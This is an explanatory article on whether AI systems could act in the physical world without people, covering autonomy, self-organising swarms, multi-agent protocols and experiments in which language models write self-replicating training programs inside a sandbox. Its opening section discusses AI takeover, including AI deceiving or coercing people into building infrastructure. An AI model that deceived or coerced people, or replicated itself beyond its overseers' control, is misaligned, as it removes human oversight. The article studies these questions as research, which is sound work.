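# Whether artificial intelligence could organise itself and act in the physical world without human direction

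## What the question asks

Autonomy, in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), means acting without human direction. A vacuum cleaner that crosses a room with nobody steering it has some autonomy, and so does a program that searches the web and drafts a report while its user sleeps. In public debate the word also covers machines that set their own aims, and even populations of machines that would carry on if no people were left to maintain them. Whether AI could organise itself and act in the physical world without people depends on which of these is meant.

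"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for self and law. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, identify two everyday senses of the word. One is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. The other is the ability to look after oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live alone *autonome*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no standard way to classify or measure how autonomous an AI system is. The choice of meaning can change how researchers interpret an experiment. People who hesitate to deal with a robot may dislike losing control or may find its intelligence threatening, and *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that the explanation depends on what the researcher understood autonomy to mean.

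Self-organisation is order that arises among parts from their own interactions, with no part or outsider arranging the whole. It is separate from autonomy, since a single robot can be autonomous without it.

### Where the question comes from

In the 1940s a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a device measures the effect of its last action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. At the end of the decade the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol that steered by light and touch and could return to a lit hutch to recharge. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the first systematic attempts to divide work between people and machines by what each did well date from the same period. Through the 1950s and 1960s,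 cyberneticists asked how order could arise in a machine that nobody had arranged in detail. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could build a copy of itself from a stored description.

Today the question comes up mostly in the debate on catastrophic risk from AI, the possibility that AI systems could kill people on a vast scale or take control from them. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for that debate. It used the term for AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to survive and multiply if every human were gone. The argument for watching this milestone is that AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also end their own existence, since nobody would be left to keep the power on. The newsletter concedes that this argument does not extend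 to takeover. AI systems might hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, and they might become self-sufficient partly by deceiving or coercing people into building what they lacked. Evidence that machines cannot maintain themselves therefore bears more directly on extinction than on loss of control.

### Three degrees of autonomy

A machine has autonomy in carrying out a task when someone or something else decides what to do and the machine works out how. Amazon's warehouse robot Proteus is an example. It is a wheeled machine, less than eight inches tall, that slides under a cart of packages, lifts it and carries it towards the trucks. Many of Amazon's other robots work behind fences and follow lines of stickers on the floor, and a central controller chooses which stickers each one follows. Proteus needs neither the fences nor the stickers. Amazon says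 the robot compares its sensor readings with a stored map to work out where it is, picks its own path, and stops when a person or a cart comes too close.

Proteus moves the carts that a warehouse management system assigns to it. The system hands out work to the people and robots in the building, and sends Proteus to a cart when, for instance, a truck is about to arrive. In June 2026 Amazon presented a successor that takes instructions in ordinary language. Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said that an employee names the job and the machine works out how urgent it is, which route to take and when to go. Amazon was still piloting the machine in its laboratories at the time and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

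Putting jobs in order is a partial form of autonomy in choosing tasks. A robot with full autonomy of this kind might notice that returned goods had begun to block a loading-area door and clear them without being asked. It would still be serving Amazon's goal of keeping packages moving. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes "weak" autonomy, acting on one's own judgement towards goals that others define, from "strong" autonomy, setting one's own goals and values. Both involve choosing tasks, but only strong autonomy would let the robot decide that moving packages no longer mattered.

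Then there is the matter of staying in working order. Every two hours or so Proteus finds the nearest charging dock, backs into it and charges for about fifteen minutes, with no help from anyone. People do nearly everything else:

- Floor monitors clear away stray objects and spills.
- Engineers manage the software and handle repairs.
- Every thirteen weeks technicians take the robot apart, clean its cameras, sensors and wheels, run diagnostic tests and replace any parts that need it.

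Conor Vance, a technician at the Nashville warehouse, told Amazon that without this work the robot could not see, and could not move once its wheels wore out. Autonomy in sustaining oneself would require Proteus, or other machines working with it, to do all of these jobs. Machines would also have to make the wheels and generate the electricity.

Biologists hold living things to a stricter standard still. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system deals with its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether it produces and maintains itself. Many robots have the behavioural kind. A living cell has both because, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains, it keeps replacing its own decaying components as part of its operation. Proteus can be switched off for a month and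 stay intact, whereas a cell that stops working falls apart. The standard set for cells is too strict for practical purposes. A robot that relied on other robots for all its repairs would still count as part of a self-sustaining system, so long as no person had to step in anywhere.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

Any machine that responds to the world, however autonomous, repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts. A thermostat is about the simplest example. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with a setting, and switches the heating on or off. Proteus runs the same cycle with more parts. Its sensors detect a cart in its path, its software decides to stop, and its wheels brake. An actuator, such as a motor, is a device that turns a signal into movement or force. A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does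 next. Engineers once wrote these programs mostly by hand, but now they usually have a computer learn them from examples or from trial and error.

Much of the recent interest in robots comes from adding a foundation model to this cycle. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as those behind today's chatbots. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network gives useful outputs. Copying the weights copies the model, which makes software much easier to duplicate than a robot's body. Anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run a second copy of a model, whereas building a second Proteus requires a factory.

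By itself, a foundation model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, taking in observations, acting through tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a robot arm, and receiving the results. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its observations, memory and tools and carries out its decisions.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes how such a system handles a request to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. The model breaks the job into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup. It calls a vision program, and the harness records where the cup is and when the camera saw it there. The model then calls a grasping skill, which moves the arm, and uses a new observation to check that the gripper holds the cup securely. After the cup is down, the model checks that the table is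 supporting it in the right place.

Checking matters because a command can run exactly as written and still fail. In a variation on the example, the grasping skill reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The model traces the miss to a handle that hid the chosen grip point, looks from another side and tries a different grasp. Grid Robotics divides the check into four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next. They are whether the robot accepted the command, whether the movement has ended, whether the physical effect has occurred, and whether that effect is what the person wanted.

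A person can also make a robot's decisions by controlling it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. On video, a teleoperated robot may look just like an autonomous one, so a film of one folding shirts is good evidence about its hands but very little evidence about its software. Grid Robotics reports that the company 1X sells its household humanoid, NEO, with remote supervision by a 1X expert for chores the robot cannot yet do alone. Human help can also be more occasional, as with one of Amazon's picking robots, which signals workers to take over the items it cannot handle.

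### Why the degrees must be kept apart

People often take evidence of one degree of autonomy as evidence of another. *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026), a report on the successor to Proteus from the news site Engadget, explains just below its headline that employees can direct the robot in plain language. Both statements can be true if "fully autonomous" refers to carrying out a task. A reader would be wrong to conclude from the headline that the robot chooses its own work or needs no technicians.

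Formal scales leave the same gap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. Their scale runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that classifications include fully autonomous agents even though none is yet in operation. Even the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale covers only tasks and oversight, and not who maintains the hardware, for example by replacing a burnt-out power supply. Grid Robotics proposes a ladder that rises from a single skill, such as picking up a cup, through a complete task and a workflow of several tasks, to a standing role, such as managing a household's breakfasts every day. The household grants that role and can withdraw it, and a robot could hold it while relying on a technician to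 service its motors.

A machine's behaviour is also an uncertain guide to its abilities because it may be able to do more than it is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without its user, and treats this as a design decision that need not match the agent's capability. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage the early Mars rovers, and left some of the rovers' capacity for independent action unused, because a failure would have cost so much. The opposite mistake, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant.

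Bradshaw and colleagues would go further and drop levels of autonomy altogether. They cite a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advised the Department of Defense to abandon its debate over how to define them. The task force argued that a mission consists of many simultaneous functions, and that the way people and machines share each one can change from moment to moment. This is a fair objection to any single scale of autonomy, but it doesn't rule out the three degrees, because they are not steps on one scale. A software agent might pick its own tasks for days but be unable to replace a failed fan in the computer it runs on, while a bacterium keeps itself going without weighing one job against another. The setting matters too. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that an ordinary thermostat works admirably in a house but wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. A claim that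 a machine is autonomous is therefore of little use unless it specifies the degree, the function and the setting.

The degrees also call for different equipment. To carry out a task, a robot needs sensors, actuators and a policy good enough for that job in that setting. Choosing tasks may require no more hardware, but it does require software that can keep track of a whole site, remember what happened across many jobs, and rank possible tasks. For machines to sustain themselves, most of the additions are physical: hands that can take apart and repair other machines, stocks of spare parts, factories to make those parts, and a supply of energy. A better foundation model might improve a robot's choice of tasks overnight, but it would not replace the robot's worn wheels.

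### What full independence would take

For machines to keep acting in the physical world with no person involved, in all three degrees at once, they would need:

1. a way for many programs and machines to arrange their joint work without anyone arranging it for them;
2. programs that can copy themselves and change over time, so that the system can spread and adapt;
3. goals that continue to guide action when nobody is giving instructions;
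4. a way to turn the decisions of an AI model into the movements of a body;
5. bodies that are strong, precise and durable enough for the work;
6. the ability to work for long periods without an intervention, which is any occasion when a person must help, reset, repair or take over a machine;
7. machines that can repair other machines and build new ones;
8. power stations, chip plants and other factories that run without people.

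## How programs and machines can organise themselves

A flock of starlings turns together although no bird leads it. Each bird responds to the few birds near it, and the movement of the flock results from those responses. Gershenson and Heylighen (2003), in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, describe a typical computer model of such a group. Scattered agents head for the centre of the group and adjust their speeds to avoid collisions. They form a tight group even though none of them has a plan of the flock.

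Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, contrasts self-organisation with central control, where one or a few elements direct the rest, as the controller does with Amazon's sticker-following robots. He also distinguishes it from a simple division of labour, in which each element does its part without needing to interact with the others. For example, clerks who each count one box of ballots and hand in a total are dividing the work, but they don't need to interact with each other to produce the result.

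### From written rules to learned ones

Cellular automata show self-organisation in its simplest form. Each is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, a cell is either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

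In a row of three live cells on an empty grid, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and one tick later it is a row again. A five-cell pattern called the "glider" reappears one square further along a diagonal every four ticks, though the rule contains nothing about movement.

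It is easy to run such a rule and see what happens, and much harder to start from a pattern and find a rule that produces it. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev of Google and three colleagues handed that search to a computer. They replaced the written rule with a small neural network, the same one in every cell, and called the result a neural cellular automaton. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* (2025) explains how the training works:

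1. The grid starts with a single live cell.
2. The network updates the cells over and over, from dozens to thousands of times.
3. The computer compares the resulting picture with a target, such as a green lizard.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring the picture closer to the target, and starts again.

Cells in the Game of Life can only be dead or alive, but the usual training method needs smooth changes, so Mordvintsev let each cell take any value between 0 and 1. He also gave the cells hidden variables, numbers that don't show in the picture but guide its growth, and had the cells update at random moments instead of all at once. His network had about 8,000 weights, compared with the 25 needed to translate the Game of Life directly into a neural network.

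If a user erases part of the finished lizard, the remaining cells grow it back, though how well they do so depends on the training. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks trained only to grow a pattern often could not maintain it, and some of the patterns exploded or decayed. Networks trained to keep the pattern stable often gained some ability to regrow it without being trained to. The strongest regrowth came from networks whose patterns the researchers had damaged during training. Sebastian Risi, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine that the random timing also helps, because a rule that has to work despite unpredictable updates can also cope with missing cells.

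Local rules can be used to answer questions as well as to produce patterns. In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Jim Crutchfield and Peter Hraber trained automata to determine whether most of their cells were alive or dead, and to turn every cell to the majority state. No cell received information from beyond its neighbours. Under the rule that emerged, regions of live and dead cells grew and shrank until the more common state filled the grid.

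People chose the target in all of this work. The lizard's growth counts as self-organisation because nobody arranges its cells once training is over, but Mordvintsev chose the lizard. Ken Stanley, an AI researcher who studies evolution, told Quanta Magazine that this is a reason for caution about drawing lessons for biology, because fish evolved without anyone specifying an ideal fish and looking for a way to encode it.

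### Measuring order

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, proposed a measure of order in a 1960 paper that his *Understanding Understanding* (2003) reprints:

R = 1 − H / Hmax

H is the system's entropy, the uncertainty (here in bits) about which of its possible states it is in. Hmax is the highest entropy the system could have. R is 0 when the system is as disordered as it can be, and 1 when its state is certain. By von Foerster's definition, a system is self-organising while R is rising.

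Suppose four agents each take one of four roles: planner, researcher, writer or checker. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible assignments. If each agent picks at random without regard to the others, all 256 are equally likely, so the entropy is H = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. This equals the maximum entropy, Hmax, so R = 0. Only 24 of the assignments, about 9%, fill every role.

If the agents respond to one another so that they always take four different roles, but which agent takes which role still varies at random, only 24 assignments remain possible. H falls to log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits and R rises to 0.43. If the agents then keep to one of those assignments, H = 0 and R = 1.

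A high score is not evidence that the agents organised themselves, because a manager who assigned the roles by hand would also produce R = 1. Four agents who all chose to be the planner every time would score 1 as well, even though the work would not get done. The result also depends on what the observer records. If the observer noted only how many agents held each role, and not which agents, the team that keeps swapping four different roles would score 1 instead of 0.43, because the counts never change.

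Gershenson and Heylighen illustrate this last point with their flock. If the agents start out scattered and motionless, their positions become more orderly as they gather, but their speeds, which were all zero, become less orderly. Whether the flock is organising or disorganising itself therefore depends on whether an observer measures position or speed. They conclude that self-organisation is a way of describing systems, not a type of system. An observer has less choice about what to measure when a machine has a job, because the job determines which kind of order is useful.

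R can also rise because Hmax grows. Suppose a fifth agent joins the role-swapping team and always takes a new, fifth role. H stays at 4.58 bits, but Hmax rises to 11.61 and R to 0.61, though the original four agents behave exactly as before. Von Foerster accepted such growth as self-organisation if the newcomers added no disorder. But the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby counted only a fall in H, arguing that changing Hmax means redefining the system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes the 1961 handout in which he made this argument.

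Von Foerster opened the same paper with the thesis that "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" He meant sealed systems. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a sealed system cannot fall, so a system that becomes more orderly has to draw on energy and order from outside. The energy need not carry instructions, and he gave the example of a box of light cubes with magnets on their faces. Half of the cubes have north poles facing outwards on all six sides, and the other half have a south pole facing outwards on one side. When someone shakes the box, nearly all of the cubes pair up. The shaking is random, but the magnets determine which cubes stick together. Von Foerster called this "order from noise".

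### Ashby's argument that no machine organises itself

Ashby had brought the term "self-organizing" into sustained use in 1947. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, nevertheless argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can do it. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook on his work, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine's organisation is the rule that takes it from its present state to its next one.
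2. To organise itself, the machine would have to change that rule.
3. If its own state triggers the change, then the rule always included the change, and the machine has followed one fixed rule throughout.
4. If something outside triggers the change, then the machine has not organised itself.
5. Treating the outside thing as part of the machine only leads back to step 3.

A thermostat that lowers its own setting at night illustrates step 3. Its rule was always "20 degrees by day and 16 by night", so lowering the setting doesn't change the rule. The argument also covers a learning program, in which a training procedure changes the weights. If the program rewrites the training procedure too, it does so by running instructions on a processor whose rules stay the same.

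The argument is sound if one accepts its first step, but it proves little about machines in particular, because if the laws of physics are fixed, no animal or person organises itself in Ashby's sense either. One objection in the notebook is that most people do not use the word in his sense. Ashby also allowed a looser meaning. In *More on self-organisation varieties*, Berrisford (2017) quotes him as finding it "perfectly straightforward" that separate parts should join up, as the magnetic cubes do. But he ruled out a machine that changes by itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one.

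Ashby wrote that a machine can organise itself within a larger whole when it is coupled to another machine. He had built such an arrangement, the homeostat, in the 1940s. Its lower level reacted to disturbances, and its upper level reset the lower level's connections at random whenever those reactions failed. Lecture slides by Di Paolo (2006) describe the general scheme as a double feedback. One loop links the system to its surroundings through sensing and movement. The other monitors a few essential variables, such as an animal's body temperature, and changes the system's settings when any of them leaves its safe range. The whole has adapted if it then reaches a new balance.

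Ashby's argument rules out a machine that improves with no fixed rule at any level and nothing outside it to respond to. The outside influence, x, need not be a person and could be a second program, a sloping floor or a falling battery reading. The argument also implies that some standard of good and bad, such as the safe range of the essential variables, must exist before the improvement starts. The discussion of goals covers where such standards could come from.

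### Groups of language-model agents

Groups of AI agents can now divide up work among themselves in ordinary language. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) studied how much freedom helps them. Her experiment included more than 25,000 task runs, with groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight large language models (foundation models trained mainly on text). The tasks were office work of increasing difficulty, from a security review in a single field to conflicts with no single correct answer between a chief executive, lawyers and a finance chief.

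She compared eight protocols (rules for who acts when and what each agent can see) and reported results for four. In a pilot, eight agents running the model GPT-4.1-mini worked on tasks from the two harder levels. Another model scored their solutions from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use.

| Protocol | How the agents settle their roles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns a role to each of the others | 0.640 |
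| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order; each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All announce the roles they intend to take, then all decide at once | 0.510 |
| Shared | All decide at once, with access only to a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The fixed order with free choice of roles beat full freedom by 44%. Dochkina then compared the fixed order with central coordination in groups of 16 agents running a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fixed order scored 0.875 and central coordination 0.767, a lead of 14%. With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the fixed order led by just over 12%.

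Von Foerster's measure helps to explain the pattern. Agents that all choose at once are close to the independent pickers with R = 0, who fill four roles only 9% of the time, and Dochkina attributes the Shared protocol's poor result to agents duplicating one another's roles. When agents act in turn, each choice narrows the next agent's options. The 44% therefore does not isolate how much freedom hurts performance, because the agents with the most freedom also had the least information about what the others were doing. A fairer trial of full self-organisation would let agents see one another's finished work and decide for themselves when to step in, but Dochkina did not report one.

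The finding about weaker models is less certain. With eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher when the agents chose their roles freely than when their roles were fixed, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina infers that rigid structure works better below some threshold of ability, but she reports this reversal only for GLM-5. GLM-5 also scored 12.2% higher when its agents chose their roles in a fixed order than it did under central coordination, so a weaker model may need more structure but not a central coordinator.

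Larger groups did about as well as smaller ones. On the simplest tasks, groups of 64 and 256 agents scored 0.964 and 0.967, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the largest groups, about 45% of the agents sat out. This was often sensible, and in one experiment with the fixed order, 38 of the 60 idle agents had chosen to withdraw. In a separate test with 32 agents, Dochkina removed some agents or swapped the model behind a quarter of them, and the quality of the work recovered within one round. The agents still did worse on the most difficult tasks, scoring 0.614, compared with 0.986 on the easiest.

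The agents chose their roles and whether to take part. People supplied nearly everything else, including the overall mission, the protocol and the scoring scheme that the judging model applied. All the tasks were synthetic, and no human judges checked the scores. A model acting as judge may, for example, favour long answers. Some of what people supplied would be easy to automate. A program could draw up a speaking order, for instance. Dochkina also suggests letting such systems tune their own protocols by experiment while people set the mission and values, but she has not tried this.

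### Robot swarms

Unlike a software agent, a robot that changes roles has to travel to where the work is. The landmark demonstration of self-organisation in physical machines used a swarm of 1,024 Kilobots, which Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal described in *Programmable Self-Assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014). A Kilobot is about three centimetres across and moves on stiff legs by vibrating. It exchanges infrared messages with robots a few body-widths away and can judge their distance but not their direction.

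The researchers gave every robot the same program and the same picture of a shape, such as a star or the letter K, and placed four robots by hand to mark the starting point. Each robot counted how many neighbour-to-neighbour steps separated it from the start. Robots on the outer edge of the swarm set off first, moving around it. They calculated their positions from their distances to robots with known positions, and stopped once they had found a place inside the shape. Forming a shape took about twelve hours. No controller steered individual robots, and the swarm coped with slow robots and traffic jams.

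However, the robots could not choose the shape, pick anything up or repair one another, and people had to charge them.

*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (Moreno, Faina and colleagues, 2025) describes cubes built from circuit boards by a group in Copenhagen. Each cube has a small processor, a coloured light and connectors on all six faces. The bricks cannot move themselves, but they all run the same learned rule, a neural cellular automaton. Together they must identify which of seven shapes they form, such as a table, a boat or a guitar. Each brick can communicate only with the bricks it touches and has no information about its own position.

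Each brick keeps a list of 28 numbers. Seven score the possible answers, twenty serve as memory, and one marks whether the brick is alive. About every three seconds, the brick exchanges lists with its neighbours and runs the network again. Moreno and colleagues built four objects, from a guitar of 26 bricks to a round table of 197, and ran each three times. Every brick reached the right answer in every run, within about 70 seconds. In simulation, the network was right 98.97% of the time on the 487 shapes used to train it, but only 85% on houses.

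The researchers also switched off communication in some of the bricks. The plane and the boat did nearly as well with 15% of their bricks silent, but the guitar was fragile because one silent brick in its narrow neck could cut off communication between its two ends. A shrunken table, a shape not included in the network's training, was misidentified as a chair. These failures show a general weakness of relying on neighbours, since information that has only one path through the group is lost when that path breaks.

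Power is another constraint. The bricks pass current from one to the next, but it comes from a power supply that a person switches on. *A Rotation-Invariant Embedded Platform for (Neural) Cellular Automata* (2025) describes two problems with an earlier set of flat modules powered through a cable. All of the active modules loaded a single connection, and nobody could rearrange them while they were running. The newer platform uses portable square modules that connect to one another on any side.

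Moreno and colleagues also trained a version of their network to detect damage. On artificially damaged shapes, its cells correctly identified the direction of a missing neighbour more than 90% of the time, and the network could guide the regrowth of a shape from a few starting cells. The physical bricks have no actuators, so a person would have to fetch the missing brick and plug it in.

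## Programs that copy and change themselves

Unlike the Copenhagen group's bricks, a program can copy itself to make a replacement. Copying lets a system spread, but to adapt without a programmer it also needs a way to change. Natural selection provides one when things reproduce, their offspring inherit variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others.

### A description used twice

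In December 1949 von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on machines that build machines. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and that a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as rules for the work, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. Yet living things have produced descendants more elaborate than themselves. He concluded that machines above a critical size can build their equals or better, while those below it can build only simpler machines. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts.

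Self-copying raises a further difficulty. A machine that builds its offspring from a plan has to pass on the plan as well, but a plan that described itself would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was to use the description twice. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, sets out the scheme with a constructor A, a copier B, a controller C and a description of all three, written Φ(A + B + C):

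1. The copier duplicates the description symbol by symbol, without regard to its meaning.
2. The constructor follows one copy as instructions and builds a new A, B and C.
3. The controller hands another copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

Cells do much the same. They decode their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for their offspring. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

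The scheme also allows evolution. Suppose the machine has an extra component, D, that plays no part in reproduction, and the copier makes a mistake in the description of D. The offspring receives the altered description, builds an altered D into its own offspring, and passes the change on. A mistake in the description of A, B or C may leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Damage to the machine itself, rather than to its description, is not passed on. Rocha stresses that von Neumann was looking for the conditions for evolution, not just for copying, which even a growing crystal achieves.

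Copying a file of weights resembles the growth of a crystal, because the computer duplicates the file exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a model which copies its own file replicates but cannot evolve. This is true of the weights alone, but an agent also has a harness, instructions and stored memories, which can differ between agents with identical weights.

### A language model that trains its offspring

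Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, wanted a language model that would reproduce with inherited variation. He followed von Neumann's scheme, using a "genome" that is both a computer program and a piece of text for a model to learn. A sandboxed program called the box supplies the environment and applies the same rules to every model:

1. The box gives a model the prompt "Let there be life!", and the model writes out its genome.
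2. The box runs the genome, which creates a training program.
3. The training program builds a new network and trains it to write out the same genome after the same prompt.
4. The box prompts the new model, and the cycle starts again.

The box chooses each byte of the genome at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so a model that has memorised its genome imperfectly sometimes produces a wrong byte. These errors are the mutations. The box also cuts off network access and stops a new model from reading its parent's files, so only the genome can pass between generations.

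Hintze's starting genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network with about 1.2 million weights. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent under Hintze's direction, wrote the genome and ran the experiments. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each. In the three samples, 14, 15 and 14 offspring were exact copies. All the others had a fatal error, such as a misspelt file name that caused the new model to be saved where the box would not look for it.

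Of the 60 offspring, 43 (71.7%) were exact copies, which gives an estimate of the error rate. If every byte has the same independent chance q of being wrong, the chance of copying all 1,791 bytes correctly is (1 − q)^1791. Setting this equal to 0.717 gives q ≈ 0.00019, or about 1.9 errors per 10,000 bytes. At that rate, a genome ten times as long would be copied perfectly about 4% of the time (0.717^10).

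Longer genomes can still often be copied exactly, because the error rate depends on how well the model memorises. In a later experiment with a much larger model, Hintze used a genome of 14,258 bytes. At the small model's error rate, about 7% of copies would be exact, but 11 of 16 offspring were. That corresponds to about 0.26 errors per 10,000 bytes, one-seventh of the small model's rate.

Every mutation of the 1,791-byte genome was fatal, so Hintze could not use it to test whether offspring inherit mutations. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that the computer copies but never runs. These comments served as von Neumann's D. A mutation changed "ever" to "evs." in one offspring's comments. All 20 of its offspring carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

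Hintze next tested whether other AI models could write such a genome, giving them a prompt that explained the box in detail. Of nine flagship models, five produced a genome whose offspring also reproduced: GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Laguna S 2.1. Grok 4.7 offered plans but no code, and Nemotron 3 Ultra also failed. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model had written the study's own genomes, and another model was unavailable. Two of seven mid-sized models with downloadable weights succeeded, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the eighteen models Hintze ran locally succeeded.

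The failures are weak evidence, since most models had only one conversation of at most five rounds. The successes show that models from several companies can do the programming, but not that a model would attempt it unasked, because the prompt specified both the task and the kind of network to build.

### What selection can and cannot improve

To see selection at work, Hintze needed a replicator with room to improve. He designed one that learned so slowly that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, and he stored its training settings in comment lines, where a mutation could alter them without breaking the program. He then ran a population of 100. Each member received a fixed budget of computation, B, and spent C of it on training. Every offspring cost a further R, so the number of offspring was

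k = (B − C) / R, rounded down and never below zero.

With B = 40 trillion operations, C = 15.6 trillion and R = 1 trillion, the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next generation from them at random. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the gain. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. As a result, the network was slightly wider in one case and learned faster in the other.

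In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze selected parents by how quickly they trained. A mutant that barely trained at all took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Replicators could also learn a task. In one lineage, the genome included 64 letters that controlled a simulated catcher, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Part of the training program varied those letters while leaving the rest of the genome nearly constant. Selection on the score produced a perfect catcher after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics card. Traits decayed when they were not rewarded. In another lineage, for example, only 84 of 100 initially correct answers to factual questions were still correct after 300 steps.

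Hintze also used the weights themselves as the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied the weights with small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, again with the block-catching task. Average scores rose from 50% to no more than 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, 75 populations died out because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. Another twelve stopped mutating because, in nearly every surviving member, the line that added the random changes had turned into a comment, so it no longer ran.

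Those twelve populations had evolved to copy themselves exactly. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that never mutates leaves more working offspring than one that does. Digital copying, unlike biological copying, can be perfectly accurate, so Hintze suggests that evolution in such replicators may bring itself to a halt. This is an obstacle to evolution through random errors, but less of one for an agent that can examine its own program and change it deliberately.

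### The cost of teaching a child

The small replicators learn little besides their genomes, but a useful language model learns far more than any genome could hold. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and is among the smallest pre-trained language models, learned from about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and does not store them verbatim. To reproduce without copying its weights, it would have to generate text for its child to learn from.

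Hintze trained this model to write out the 14,258-byte genome. The genome's program samples text from the parent model and uses it to train a new network of the same design, starting from random weights. After training on 2 billion tokens, the child network copied the genome well but lacked most of its parent's other abilities.

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
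| Easy Python tasks passed | 81% | 39% |
| Medium Python tasks passed | 64% | 14% |
| Hard Python tasks passed | 34% | 0% |

This poor copy took about two days to make on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics card, or three on a high-end consumer card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would answer 57 of the questions and take 10 to 16 days to make. Making 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. More training may not close the gap between child and parent. His best-fitting curve levels off when the child's margin over chance on standard benchmarks is 41% of its parent's, though a straight line fits the data equally well.

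Hintze did not obtain a lasting lineage from this model either. He used a genome from one child to train a grandchild on 100 million tokens, but the grandchild had no working offspring.

For now, the models that can write a replicator take too much computation to reproduce by teaching. The smallest model that wrote one has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. The computation needed to train on each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so at that size even the two-day copy would take about three months on the same card, if the card had enough memory. Flagship models are larger still and would take longer.

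Hintze describes, but did not test, a method that would need less computation. A model would copy its weights exactly, then train the copy further on a collection of text that the copy inherits and alters. The copy would keep its parent's knowledge, and the text would introduce variation.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

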